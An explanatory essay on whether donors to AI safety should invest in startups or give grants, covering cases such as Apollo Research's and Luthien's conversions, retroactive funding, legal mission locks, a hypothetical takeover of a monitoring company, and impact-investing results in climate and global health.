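Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* sets out this choice for the blog's small-grants programme. Investing might make the programme pay for itself, but it would require legal work and some venture investing skills. The programme might also hesitate to fund competitors of companies it owned shares in. One of Ovelle's founders replied in a comment on the blog that the programme should invest, although a donation would have suited Ovelle better. The founder thinks that venture firms neglect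 slower projects with large social benefits, and that some of these could earn unusually high returns.

The choice should depend on who benefits from the work. If the monitoring company would have studied rare failures anyway, a $200,000 grant frees $200,000 for sales and the shareholders get most of the benefit, so the donor might as well have asked for shares. If the company would never have paid for the study and has to publish it, most of the benefit goes to other people, and the donor has little reason to ask for a stake.

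In *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025), Astral Codex Ten planned to replace some grants to startups with SAFEs, and to ask other grantees for a claim on future shares if their projects ever became companies. Some past grantees had become valuable, and the programme wanted to reinvest part of such gains. It promised to keep choosing projects for their charitable value and to let anyone with a good reason opt out, including people who were nervous about signing something they didn't understand. The opt-out helps inexperienced applicants, but it may also let the most commercially minded founders avoid the claim.

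### When donors' work ends up with shareholders

American charities can't exist to enrich private owners. According to Stanford Law School, a grant can leave a company with some profit, but the profit must be incidental compared with the charitable benefit. It is hard to judge whether profit is incidental when a grant pays for research that later becomes a product.

Some funders deal with this through conditions on intellectual property. The Gates Foundation lets companies profit in rich countries if they also supply poor people at an affordable price. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative requires free access for academic and non-commercial work, and also lets other companies use the results before they have a commercial product. An AI safety funder could similarly let the engineers sell their software to businesses while giving independent evaluators free use of it.

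The problem is harder when a whole nonprofit team starts a company. Astral Codex Ten wrote that its grantmakers felt like "chumps" when this happened, because anyone who paid after the change got shares, while the grantmakers got nothing. It also doubted that it could enforce a claim on shares in a company that didn't exist yet. A reader who had been in the same position felt like a chump at first, but later considered the new company one of the best results of any donation they had made.

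When Apollo Research became a company in January 2026, it dealt with the legal side by hiring a specialist firm to value the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit, then buying it at that price. It had told foundations in advance that it might become a company. The nonprofit's remaining money will go towards its original mission, for example by supporting the science of scheming or the field of evaluations.

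A fair price keeps the charity from giving away an asset, but it doesn't compensate donors for the risk they took. Suppose donors put $1 million into each of five projects, four fail, and the fifth produces intellectual property worth $2 million. If a company pays the full market price for it, the charities will still have only $2 million from $5 million of grants. Investors who had backed the same five projects would have expected the successful one to cover the losses on the other four.

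The valuation probably also left out much of what made Apollo attractive to investors, such as its staff's experience and its relationships with AI developers. Donors had paid for the years it took to build these, but a nonprofit can't sell its employees' knowledge. Apollo didn't announce the price, so outsiders can't compare it with the grants. But donors did get the research they paid for, and nobody had promised them a financial return.

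The nonprofit could have asked for shares, which would have given it part of any later gain. Taylor (2025) announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that OpenAI's nonprofit would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. For a group like Apollo's nonprofit, shares would be riskier than cash. They would also give a charity that wants to support independent evaluations a financial interest in one evaluator.

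### Paying for results afterwards

Retroactive funding is meant to reward early donors without creating a company. A funder looks at finished work and pays for the good it did. This resembles an advance purchase commitment, in which a buyer promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, but the retroactive funder usually hasn't promised a price. Impact certificates let other people pay for the work in the meantime. If an investor gives a team $50,000 for half of its certificates and a funder later awards a $150,000 prize, the investor gets $75,000. If there is no prize, the investor loses the $50,000.

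One such market, on Manifund's platform, let people invest in more than 50 proposals and win money they could use only for charity. Astral Codex Ten, one of the funders that would award prizes, had promised to judge finished projects by the same standards as new applications, then realised that this made little sense because finished projects have a track record. The next year it half-jokingly admitted that it had forgotten about the investors until Manifund's founder reminded it. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that Astral Codex Ten still hadn't got to the certificates. A certificate is worth almost nothing if the few funders who award prizes lose interest, whereas an investor in a startup can at least look for another buyer.

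Certificates may also encourage reckless projects. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing a lot of good and a 20% chance of doing equally serious harm. On average it makes things worse, but an investor can win a large prize and can't lose more than the purchase price.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) version rewards people by giving them influence instead of money. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 "speculators" have budgets totaling about $20 million, from which they can recommend quick grants. In SFF's example, Alice recommends $50,000 for an institute from her $200,000 budget, which leaves her $150,000.

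Evaluators in the next main round then estimate how much good the $50,000 does compared with the best use of Tallinn's money in that round, and they value it at $33,000. Tallinn decides how much to spend on topping up all the speculators' budgets, and in this example he chooses three times the total estimated value of their grants. Alice's budget therefore rises by 3 × $33,000, or $99,000, to $249,000. With a multiple of one, it would have risen only to $183,000, so a speculator can make a reasonable grant and still have less to give than before.

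The institute usually gets the same amount of money, but sooner. If evaluators in the main round recommend $150,000 in total, SFF subtracts the $50,000 the institute has already received. If they recommend only $30,000, the institute keeps the whole $50,000. By the time SFF announced its 2025 recommendations, the groups it listed had received $6.74 million in speculation grants, and only $0.59 million of that exceeded what evaluators recommended for them. That suggests speculators are good at predicting what evaluators will recommend, though the list seems to leave out any groups for which evaluators recommended nothing.

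A speculator who backs an idea that is unpopular with evaluators loses budget even if the idea later turns out to be right, so speculators have a reason to predict evaluators' choices rather than look for the best research. Speculators also influence which projects the evaluators consider, since more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had already received a speculation grant.

### Did early money for Timaeus grow 53-fold?

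Manifund (2026) used Timaeus, the research group that merged into Resolution, to show what early donors might earn if grants worked like shares. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's $160 million grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised that year. On that basis, the $143,000 that came through Manifund would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regranting programme has had available to give in total.

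The calculation assumes that Timaeus sells the same share of itself each year. If that share is 20%, the $599,700 implies a value of $3 million in 2023, and the $32 million implies $160 million in 2026. But each later round of funding would have diluted the early investors' stakes. Timaeus raised more money in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists one grant of $1,557,000 for its running costs. Three sales of 20% would leave the first investors with 0.8³, or 51%, of their original stake.

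Resolution is also sure of only $108 million of its grant.

| Change to Manifund's calculation | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | $7.6M |
| Credit Timaeus with 5% | 13 | $1.9M |
| Credit Timaeus with 50% | 133 | $19.1M |
| Count only the $108M | 36 | $5.15M |
| Include dilution | 27 | $3.9M |
| Count only the $108M and include dilution | 18 | $2.6M |

With either dilution or the smaller grant, this one success no longer pays for the whole regranting programme. The result depends even more on the 20% of the credit assigned to Timaeus. Manifund chose that figure to be cautious, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus but Geoffrey Irving may deserve much of the credit. It would be better to estimate how much Coefficient Giving would have offered Irving's team without Timaeus. If it would have offered $140 million, Timaeus added $20 million,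 or 12.5% of the grant. If it would have offered the full $160 million, then even if Timaeus's research is good, it added nothing to the grant.

Even if the percentage were correct, the grant wouldn't measure value. Someone who buys shares at a high price expects to get more than that back, whereas Coefficient is paying for work that Resolution still has to do. If one of two equally promising teams needed more computing power, it would get the larger grant, and its early donors would appear to have chosen better. Grants have also grown across the field. Coefficient's annual commitments to AI safety rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so a group that merely kept pace would show a multiple of six. Adjusting for that growth reduces the multiple of 18 to about three.

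Manifund also picked Timaeus after it had succeeded, and suggests that the grant to it may have been the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. A venture fund would have to average its best investment with all its failures, so a fair estimate for Manifund would cover every regrant from that year, including those to projects that have since closed.

Manifund's better argument is that its grant saved Timaeus months. It cites a prediction in the scenario *AI 2040* that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when AI takes over its research, so starting safety work three months earlier could matter a great deal. A retroactive funder could pay for the months saved, based on what the team did with them, without deciding how much of the $160 million to credit to the first grant.

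## Legal terms meant to hold a company to its safety mission

A mission lock is a legal or governance term meant to keep a company to its stated purpose when its owners or circumstances change. The donor and the three engineers may agree completely about the importance of rare failures when the donor invests. Five years later, new investors may own most of the company, a larger firm may want to buy it, or the company may be a month from running out of cash. Locks differ in what they block, who can enforce them and how easily the people they restrain can remove them.

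### What public benefit status requires

Most American startups that want outside investors incorporate in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of such a corporation to balance the benefit named in its charter against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. The law doesn't set how much weight each must get, so a company whose charter promised to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe could spend half its budget on safety research or a fiftieth of it.

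Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved it. A board that turns down a large contract for safety reasons is therefore well protected against shareholders who wanted the money. But a board that accepts the contract has the same protection. PBC status therefore helps directors who already want to put safety first, but does little to compel directors who don't.

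Few people can sue over how directors strike the balance. Directors owe no duty to the public, even if the charter names the public's safety as the benefit. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. SAIF's standard 1% wouldn't be enough by itself, and the donor's 8% would be enough only once the SAFE had converted. The company must also report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. It can keep the report private unless its charter or bylaws require publication, and a donor could ask for that requirement before investing.

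Shareholders can also end a company's benefit corporation status. Delaware required approval from two-thirds of the shares until 2020, when it lowered the threshold to a simple majority (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware’s General Corporation Law*, 2020). Almost every other state with a similar law required two-thirds at the time (Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming*, 2020). Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and quietly gave up the status in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI was still calling itself a benefit corporation in court a year later.

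### Mission seats and extra votes

Apollo Research has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for mission directors, who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The board has three seats so far, so the other two directors can outvote him. If it grows to six, the two mission directors would need one more vote to force a tie.

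A mission director can still see the company's plans early, argue against them and resign publicly. This may be enough when the other directors are undecided. Apollo didn't say in its announcement who chooses or can remove the mission directors. This matters a lot because whoever elects a director can usually also dismiss them. Apollo said it was still working on other governance terms.

Luthien, which is developing products for AI coding agents, left more of these legal terms for later when it changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation in 2026. It made the change mainly for speed. It found grants too slow for a fast-growing market, and it had joined Seldon's accelerator, which required a for-profit company. It was also still waiting for the IRS to let donors deduct their gifts. Luthien dealt with its earlier funders case by case. It had no intellectual property to buy from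 the nonprofit because the founders had assigned theirs directly to the company.

Luthien's charter provides for a Class M director, whom an outside "Mission Guardian Entity" would elect. But Luthien has put off the appointment without setting a deadline, so for now no one can use the seat to block decisions. Both founders have signed pledges to follow the mission. They also hold Class B shares with seven times the usual votes, which they describe as protection through the early funding rounds.

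If the founders own a fraction *f* of the shares, their part of the vote is

7*f* / (7*f* + 1 − *f*)

With their extra votes, the founders keep a majority until their share of the company falls to one-eighth, so outsiders could own 87% of it and still lose every vote. This strongly protects the mission against investors, but it also lets the founders abandon it. They could also give up the extra votes if the company were short of cash and a new investor demanded it.

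### Trusts, special shares and foundations

A trust can elect directors without owning a significant part of the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Luthien cites as a model for its guardian, is the largest test of this idea. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of the board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the terms as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, though the majority required grows over time.

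A trust also has to use its powers. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats on Anthropic's seven-seat board had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's directors therefore held only three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. The trust agreement wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't check how large a majority was needed to dissolve the trust.

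When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it planned to give its seven co-founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters other than the trust's directors (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The share would lapse once the group holding it had included fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. After most of the founders left, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

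A simpler way to use a special share would be for a startup to issue one, with no right to profits, to an outside charity and require the charity's consent before the company is sold, drops its public benefit or closes its research. The charity could go to court if the company acted without its consent. The charter would have to cover mergers and asset sales explicitly, or a buyer might use one to get around the veto. The charity might also consent too easily, especially if it hoped for donations from the company.

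Under foundation ownership, a nonprofit controls the company directly. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit business and holds shares in it worth about $130 billion. State attorneys general supervise charities, so they can also help enforce this arrangement. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control, and critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the change. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan five months later and made further changes after talks with both offices. But a foundation that gets its wealth from one company may hesitate to stop that company from selling a profitable product.

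### A takeover offer for the monitoring company

Suppose the monitoring company is a Delaware PBC, and a larger firm offers $100 million for it. The buyer wants the software but would end the research on rare failures. The three founders and the lead investor each own 20% of the company, employees together own 12% and the donor owns 8%. The board's three members are the founder who runs the company, a partner from the lead investor and a mission director.

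The chief executive and the investor want to sell, but the mission director does not. The board approves the sale by two votes to one, but the sale also needs a majority of the shares. The other two founders and the donor vote against it, but they hold only 48%. The chief executive, the investor and the employees hold the other 52%, so the sale goes ahead. The donor receives $8 million, and the research ends.

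PBC status would have let the two directors refuse the sale. Morrison Foerster's *Maintaining Impact Through M&A* explains that a PBC's board can consider more than shareholder value when selling the company. But nothing required the directors to refuse. The donor owns enough shares to sue, but would have to do so before the sale closed and turned the shares into cash. The donor would probably lose unless a director had a conflict of interest. A director's shares alone wouldn't count as one, but the promise of a well-paid job with the buyer might.

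Other terms would change the result, as the table shows. The last column assumes that all three founders want to sell.

| Term | Two founders object | All founders want to sell |
|---|---|---|
| PBC status and one mission seat | Sale passes with 52% | Sale passes with 92% |
| Charter requires two-thirds of shares for any sale | Sale fails | Sale passes |
| Founders' shares have seven votes each | Sale fails with 37% | Sale passes with 98% |
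| Trust elects two of the three directors, and 75% of shares can dissolve it | Trust can stop the sale | Shareholders can dissolve the trust and sell |
| Outside charity holds a special share with a veto | Charity can stop the sale | Charity can stop the sale |
| Foundation holds most of the votes | Foundation can stop the sale | Foundation can stop the sale |

Delaware's old two-thirds rule would have helped only if the buyer had exchanged PBC shares for ordinary ones. Mondaq's *Delaware Legislature Passes Amendment on Public Benefit Corporations* reports that the 2020 change lowered the requirement for such mergers to a majority. The founders could still write a two-thirds rule into their own charter, which would cost little and let the two who objected block the sale together.

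Only the charity's veto and the foundation's votes work in both cases, because neither depends on the founders or on shareholders. Even then, the buyer could offer the engineers jobs instead of buying the company. Legal terms like these can keep the company's name, software and money from the buyer, but they can't make anyone stay and do the research.

### What impact investors put in their contracts

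Impact investors seldom protect a company's mission beyond their own exit. In *Contracts with (Social) benefits*, Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues (2021) examined 96 agreements between impact funds and 93 companies. Only 3% locked in the company's mission when the fund sold its stake.

| Term | Share of the 96 agreements |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed board seat for the fund | 80% |
| Fund can veto departures from the business plan | 43% |
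| Social or environmental benefit is measured | 20% |
| Fund has a right to information about impact | 9% |
| Mission locked in when the fund exits | 3% |
| Pay depends on impact | 2% |
| Fund has majority control | 0% |

The funds had an average of 1.4 guaranteed seats on boards of about six, and 21% of the votes. They relied mainly on board representation, as Apollo does with its mission seats. Funds that aimed for market returns had a veto over the business plan more often than funds that accepted lower returns (49% against 27%). Geczy and colleagues suggest that funds seeking market returns may need stricter terms because their interests differ more from those of the other party.

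The agreements come from only 15 funds that volunteered them, and few of the companies resembled an AI startup. Most of the documents were term sheets, which summarise a deal before lawyers write the full contract, so some final contracts may have been stricter. Even so, a safety donor shouldn't assume that a fund with a strong mission statement has negotiated terms that lock in a company's mission, and can ask to see the fund's standard terms.

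### What happens to missions after a sale

An earlier study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School was more reassuring. Generocity's *This impact investment report offers good news* (2015) reports that the study analysed 52 exits and found missions well preserved after investors left. But the findings relied largely on fund managers' reports on their own investments, according to Invest with Values. In ImpactAlpha's *Great expectations for financial returns but questions about preservation of mission*, Cathy Clark of Duke University called the managers' view that profit and purpose rarely conflict "a belief-based answer, not a data-driven answer".

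A company's mission could survive a sale without protective legal terms if the product itself provides the benefit. A buyer of a solar power company can hardly stop producing clean energy without closing the business. But a buyer of the monitoring company could close the research and keep selling the software.

ECGI's *Can purpose survive the buyer?*, by a lawyer who works on mergers, compares several food and drink companies. Coca-Cola bought Innocent Drinks in stages between 2009 and 2013, and Innocent still gives 10% of its profits to social and environmental causes. Mars bought KIND after three years as a minority owner and kept it as a separate business. The lawyer attributes these outcomes to gradual sales and founders who stayed involved. Coca-Cola also bought Honest Tea in stages, and Honest Tea's founder stayed until 2019, but Coca-Cola discontinued the tea three years later. A gradual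 sale and an involved founder may therefore delay the loss of a company's mission without preventing it.

Ben & Jerry's had much stronger protection. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, the merger agreement gave an independent board authority over its social mission. The relationship broke down after 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business as Magnum. Magnum introduced retroactive nine-year term limits, which removed three directors, including the chair. By January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone, and the other two had links to Magnum and Unilever (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)).

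The directors had already sued, accusing Unilever of censoring Ben & Jerry's and trying to dismantle its board. Unilever denied the censorship. In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The judge found that the merger agreement gave the independent directors certain powers but not the right to sue on the company's behalf. They can still challenge the new rules on who may serve on the board (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). Ten days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors (Mirza, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*, 2026).

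The board lasted more than two decades, longer than most AI safety donors need. But founders who copy it should state in the sale agreement who can sue, who pays the lawyers, and who appoints and removes the directors. They could also make part of the purchase price depend on the research continuing, or keep a right to buy the company back if the research stops, though that right is worth little unless somebody has the money to use it.

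### What a strong lock costs

Investors will give up control when they want the shares badly enough. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, most of it after it created the trust. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to data that Lichtenberg cites. Shares in technology companies with several classes also beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. That doesn't show that locks raise returns, since founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, argued in 2024 that they needed to end the nonprofit's control to attract more investment.

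A startup may be able to bear a slightly lower valuation. If a lock led new investors to value the monitoring company at $36 million instead of $40 million, their $10 million would buy 21.7% of it instead of 20%. The donor's stake would fall to 7.8% instead of 8%, so the donor would receive about $170,000 less in a $100 million sale.

Losing buyers would cost more. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of a tenfold return made R about 0.75. If the lock reduced that chance to 15%, R would fall to 0.56, and the donor would lose the equivalent of about $190,000 in grants today on a $1 million investment. The lock is worth this loss if it can be expected to save research that would cost more than $190,000 to fund. If the company would not have adopted the lock without the donor, the donor can count its whole benefit, even if other investors would have supplied the same money.

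Locks also take time to negotiate and use. The founders have to find a guardian, pay lawyers and explain the terms to each new investor, which is presumably why Luthien postponed its Class M director. A company with three months of cash may not be able to wait for trustees to approve a rescue. An emergency exception would solve this, but an emergency is when investors have the most power to demand changes. The founders will probably get better terms if they put the lock in the charter before they raise money, when only they have to agree.

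A grant's conditions are quicker to arrange and don't restrict a future sale. The donor could give the company $200,000 to study rare failures, require it to publish the results, and pay in instalments that stop if it moves the researchers to other work. If the company misuses the money, the donor can demand it back. But the company can end the research as soon as it has properly spent the last instalment and published the results. A later buyer could do the same, though it couldn't take back the published results.

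## What impact investing has achieved in climate and global health

Most AI safety startups are too young for anyone to know whether their investors will get their money back. Investors in climate and global health started earlier, and a few have tried to work out what would have happened without their money.

### The clean-technology boom

Venture firms put more than $25 billion into clean-technology startups from 2006 to 2011 and lost over half of it, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016). Fuel prices were rising, and the firms expected solar panels, batteries and biofuels to grow as software had. But more than 90% of the companies funded after 2007 failed to return even what their Series A investors had put in. Annual investment fell from over $5 billion in 2008 to $2 billion in 2013. Only 24 new companies started that year, compared with 75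 in 2007.

The results depended heavily on what a company made.

| Kind of company | Returned per $1 of Series A money |
|---|---|
| Software and software-based devices, such as Nest's thermostat | about $3.50 |
| Finance for solar farms and similar projects | 25 cents |
| Other services, such as efficiency consulting | 20 cents |
| New materials, chemicals or processes, such as Solyndra's solar tubes | about 17 cents |
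| New combinations of existing hardware, such as Better Place's electric cars and chargers | 5 cents |

Gaddy and colleagues had to estimate much of this from public data. They assumed that Series A investors owned 12% of each company at its exit, and treated a company as worthless if it had gone three years without an exit or new money. Single companies also have a large effect on the results. Series A investments from 2010 earned 45% a year with Nest included and lost 23% a year without it. Tesla raised its Series A in 2004, too early for the study, and those investors had made an estimated 26 times their money by the time it went public.

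Clean energy startups based on new science took longer to develop than the three to five years venture firms prefer to wait. They needed hundreds of millions of dollars for factories before they knew whether their technology would work. They also sold commodities such as fuel and solar panels at thin margins, and big energy companies rarely wanted to buy the startups. Medical startups face slow and expensive research too, but drug companies often buy them before a drug is ready to sell.

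These startups had a large, subsidized market. Germany paid generous incentives for renewable energy, and the American stimulus of 2009 to 2011 put over $100 billion into clean energy. But a subsidy for any clean electricity mostly benefits the makers of the cheapest panels, and conventional silicon panels from China were cheaper than anything these startups could make. The cheaper panels may have been good for the climate, but a philanthropist who had planned to give away the returns from a typical clean-technology portfolio would have had less than half of the original money to give.

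### Patient money for climate companies

Bill Gates and other wealthy investors set up Breakthrough Energy Ventures about a decade ago to back slow industrial work on climate technology. Its *Investor Update 2026* (2026) reports investments in more than 130 companies, including developers of geothermal power, nuclear fusion and long-duration energy storage. These companies have raised about $10 for every dollar the fund invested. The fund aims for "venture-scale returns" but doesn't publish what it has earned or estimate how much of the $10 the companies would have raised without it.

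In most venture funds, about a fifth of the investments produce nearly all the profit. Gates Ventures' 2020 slide deck *Breakthrough Energy Ventures* notes that the fund of that name had so far seen the inverse. If this means few companies had failed, it was too early to be reassuring, because hardware companies often fail only when they have to build factories.

Patient investors can keep a company alive for longer, but it still needs money to build factories, and that money remains scarce. Breakthrough Energy Catalyst, a related fund, started in 2021 with over $1 billion to help commercialise new green technologies. By February 2026 it had put "high hundreds of millions of dollars" into 10 companies, stopped making new investments and decided not to raise a second fund (Fintool's *Bill Gates' $1 Billion Climate Fund Halts New Investments* (2026), citing Bloomberg).

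Donors who do find return figures should check whether they are before or after fees. Cambridge Associates' *Clean Tech Company Performance Statistics 4Q25* (2026) gives returns before fees and estimates that a fund's investors typically earn about 3.2 percentage points less per year. In the earlier startup example, typical fund fees would cut the donor's return from 10.4% a year to 7.2% and the expected multiple from 2 to 1.63, almost the same as the index fund's 1.61.

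Prime Coalition, a nonprofit that has directed philanthropic money to climate companies since 2014, has better evidence on additionality. Its *Additionality in theory and practice* explains that Prime asks a committee of ordinary investors whether they expect a company to raise enough money without Prime. Prime invests only if the committee expects the company to fall short, or to raise the money on terms that would harm its climate work. Separate staff judge the climate benefit. When ordinary investors want to fund a promising company, Prime welcomes this and leaves the company to them.

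Prime then follows the companies it didn't fund and checks the committee's forecasts.

| Committee's forecast | Companies | Raised money within six months | Didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won't raise enough | 54 | 9 | 45 |
| Will raise enough | 14 | 9 | 5 |

Prime puts the committee's accuracy at 78%. A committee that always predicted failure would have been right 74% of the time, because 50 of the 68 companies failed to raise money. The forecasts are still useful, because 64% of the companies that the committee expected to succeed raised money within six months, compared with 17% of the rest.

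If the same pattern held for AI safety startups, the additional share *a* in the earlier formula would be about 0.83 for a company such a committee expected to fail and 0.36 for one it expected to succeed. Both figures are probably too high, because some companies will have raised money later. Prime also can't run the same check on the companies it funded, which may have been more attractive to other investors than those it passed over.

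It is too early to say what Prime's investments will return. Prime Coalition's *Consolidated Financial Report* shows that the holdings of its first equity fund fell from $86.6 million to $75.3 million during 2023, even though the fund invested another $3.2 million. The fund started in 2018 and can run until 2033, or 2037 with extensions. A newer fund, Azolla Ventures, raised $239 million and puts equal amounts of philanthropic and commercial money into each company (ImpactAlpha's *Prime Coalition’s Azolla Ventures raises $239 million to catalyze climate capital*). Azolla's managers judge whether a company could make money, while Prime judges additionality, or whether the company needs Azolla's money, so that managers who want to get into a popular deal don't make that decision.

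### Gates and the Global Health Investment Fund

The Gates Foundation made its first program-related investment in 2009. By 2016 it had made nearly 50, worth more than $1 billion, according to an ImpactAlpha account that the foundation sponsored and reviewed. The total included nearly $600 million in guarantees, over $200 million in shares and over $100 million in loans. The foundation expected to lose about 10% of the capital overall.

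The Gates Foundation's best-known success was with Anacor, a listed drug company. In 2013 the foundation paid Anacor to look for treatments for tuberculosis, river blindness and other diseases that mainly affect poor people. It also bought $5 million of Anacor's shares, about 2% of the company, which helped to secure the deal (Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Returns on Investment*). FA Magazine's *Gates Gets Surprise $87 Million From Neglected-Disease Stake* reports that the shares later sold for $86.7 million, about 17 times what the foundation had paid. The foundation lost its whole investment in another biotech company.

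The contract set out what Anacor would study, and the shares produced the profit. A safety donor could use the same structure with the monitoring company by paying for the study of rare failures and buying shares separately. Both payments would be easier to judge, because the donor could compare the study with other grants and the shares with other investments. The Gates Foundation puts its proceeds back into grants and new investments, and has invested in more than 90 companies (Gates Foundation's *FAQ*).

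The Global Health Investment Fund, which the foundation launched with JPMorgan Chase, shows that investors can sometimes profit from funding work on neglected diseases. Grand Challenges Canada's *Investment funds*, by one of the fund's first backers, reports that the fund received $255 million from $98 million of investments, a multiple of 2.6. One of its companies, EuBiologics, has supplied over 130 million doses of cholera vaccine to 25 countries. According to the World Bank's *GHIF*, the fund's manager said that world supplies of the vaccine had once fallen too low to meet a single country's demand.

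Some of the profit depended on a government policy. The fund committed $10 million to an Australian nonprofit that was developing a drug for river blindness. When American regulators approved the drug, they also gave the nonprofit a voucher it could sell, which entitled the holder to a faster review of another drug. The nonprofit had estimated that the voucher was worth $40 million, and the last stage of development needed $13 million (ImpactAlpha's *Global Health Investment Fund clears a profit with voucher sale*). Patients could not have paid that much for the drug, so without the voucher investors would have had little to share.

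### What Acumen counts

Acumen, a nonprofit, raises donations and invests them in companies that serve poor people. Its best-known investment is d.light, which had only a solar lantern prototype when Acumen first invested. Acumen's *d.light* explains that commercial investors considered the company too risky, and that Acumen took part in its next six funding rounds. By 2018, when Acumen sold an investment in d.light, the company had reached more than 90 million people, according to Acumen's *2018 Annual Report*.

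GiveWell had looked at Acumen years earlier and wasn't convinced. It found that Acumen didn't directly track the social impact of its companies, had no information about their effects on jobs, and declined to share how its loans had performed. Acumen later surveyed its energy companies' customers and reported that the companies had reached 81 million people, 58 million of whom had no modern energy before, and had prevented 6.4 million tons of carbon dioxide and soot emissions.

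These surveys answer part of GiveWell's criticism, but they measure what the companies did, not what Acumen's money added. Hillebrandt and Halstead used Acumen's carbon claims as their case study, and Founders Pledge describes "key gaps" in the evaluation behind those claims. Acumen's *2025 Annual Report* now reduces d.light's figures by 21% to avoid counting repeat customers more than once.

Two more discounts would bring the figure closer to Acumen's own effect. If 40% of d.light's customers would otherwise have bought a similar lantern from a rival, and there was a 30% chance that somebody else would have funded the company, the figure falls from 90 million people to about 38 million (90 × 0.6 × 0.7). That still doesn't divide the credit between Acumen and d.light's other early backers. These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would lower the figure.

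### How a promise to buy creates a customer

Instead of investing in a manufacturer, some funders offer it a volume guarantee, which promises a minimum number of sales in return for a lower price. The funder pays only if other buyers order less than the minimum, and then only for the shortfall.

The Gates Foundation and its partners made such agreements with Bayer and Merck for contraceptive implants, which cut the price from $18 to $8.50 (Clinton Health Access Initiative). Braun and Grever (2020), in *Scaling Up Access to Implants*, found that yearly purchases for the world's poorest countries rose from 1.7 million implants in 2010 to 10.8 million in 2018, and that buyers saved more than $500 million. But purchases had already reached 3.9 million in 2012, the year before the programme formed, so they grew less than threefold from then to 2018. Many other family-planning efforts began at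 about the same time, and people involved in the programme told Braun and Grever that they couldn't separate its effect from theirs.

An advance purchase commitment, also called an advance market commitment, is meant for a product that doesn't exist yet or that nobody makes in sufficient quantity. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain in *Advance Market Commitments* that once a company has paid for research and a factory, buyers can push the price down almost to the cost of making each dose, because the company would rather sell cheaply than leave the factory idle. The company expects this, so it builds too small a factory or none. Donors can prevent this by promising a better price before the company builds anything.

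The first large test was a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that then killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, and companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. The expected need was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year would get 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million. It would receive this as an extra $3.50 on each of its first 64 million doses or so, about a fifth of what it would supply over the ten years. Without the link to promised supply, a company with a small factory could have slowly collected the whole fund.

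By 2016 the pneumococcal vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the commitment, acknowledge that they have no valid way to know what would have happened without it. Their best comparison is the rotavirus vaccine, which the vaccine alliance Gavi bought for the same countries without such a commitment. Use of the pneumococcal vaccine in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than use of the rotavirus vaccine did. At the rotavirus vaccine's rate, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine, and over 12 million DALYs would have been lost.

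If the commitment caused the whole difference, $1.5 billion for 12 million DALYs is about $125 per DALY, not counting the price of the extra doses. If it caused only a fifth of the difference, the figure is $625. Both are between TPP's figures of $50 for bed nets and $860 for cash gifts. The comparison relies on a single other vaccine, and *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews, calls for further checks on the estimates.

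Gavi's final evaluation found that the commitment increased supply, mainly by making manufacturers more confident that someone would buy. It found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on new vaccines. It also concluded that demand might have been high anyway, because the disease killed so many children.

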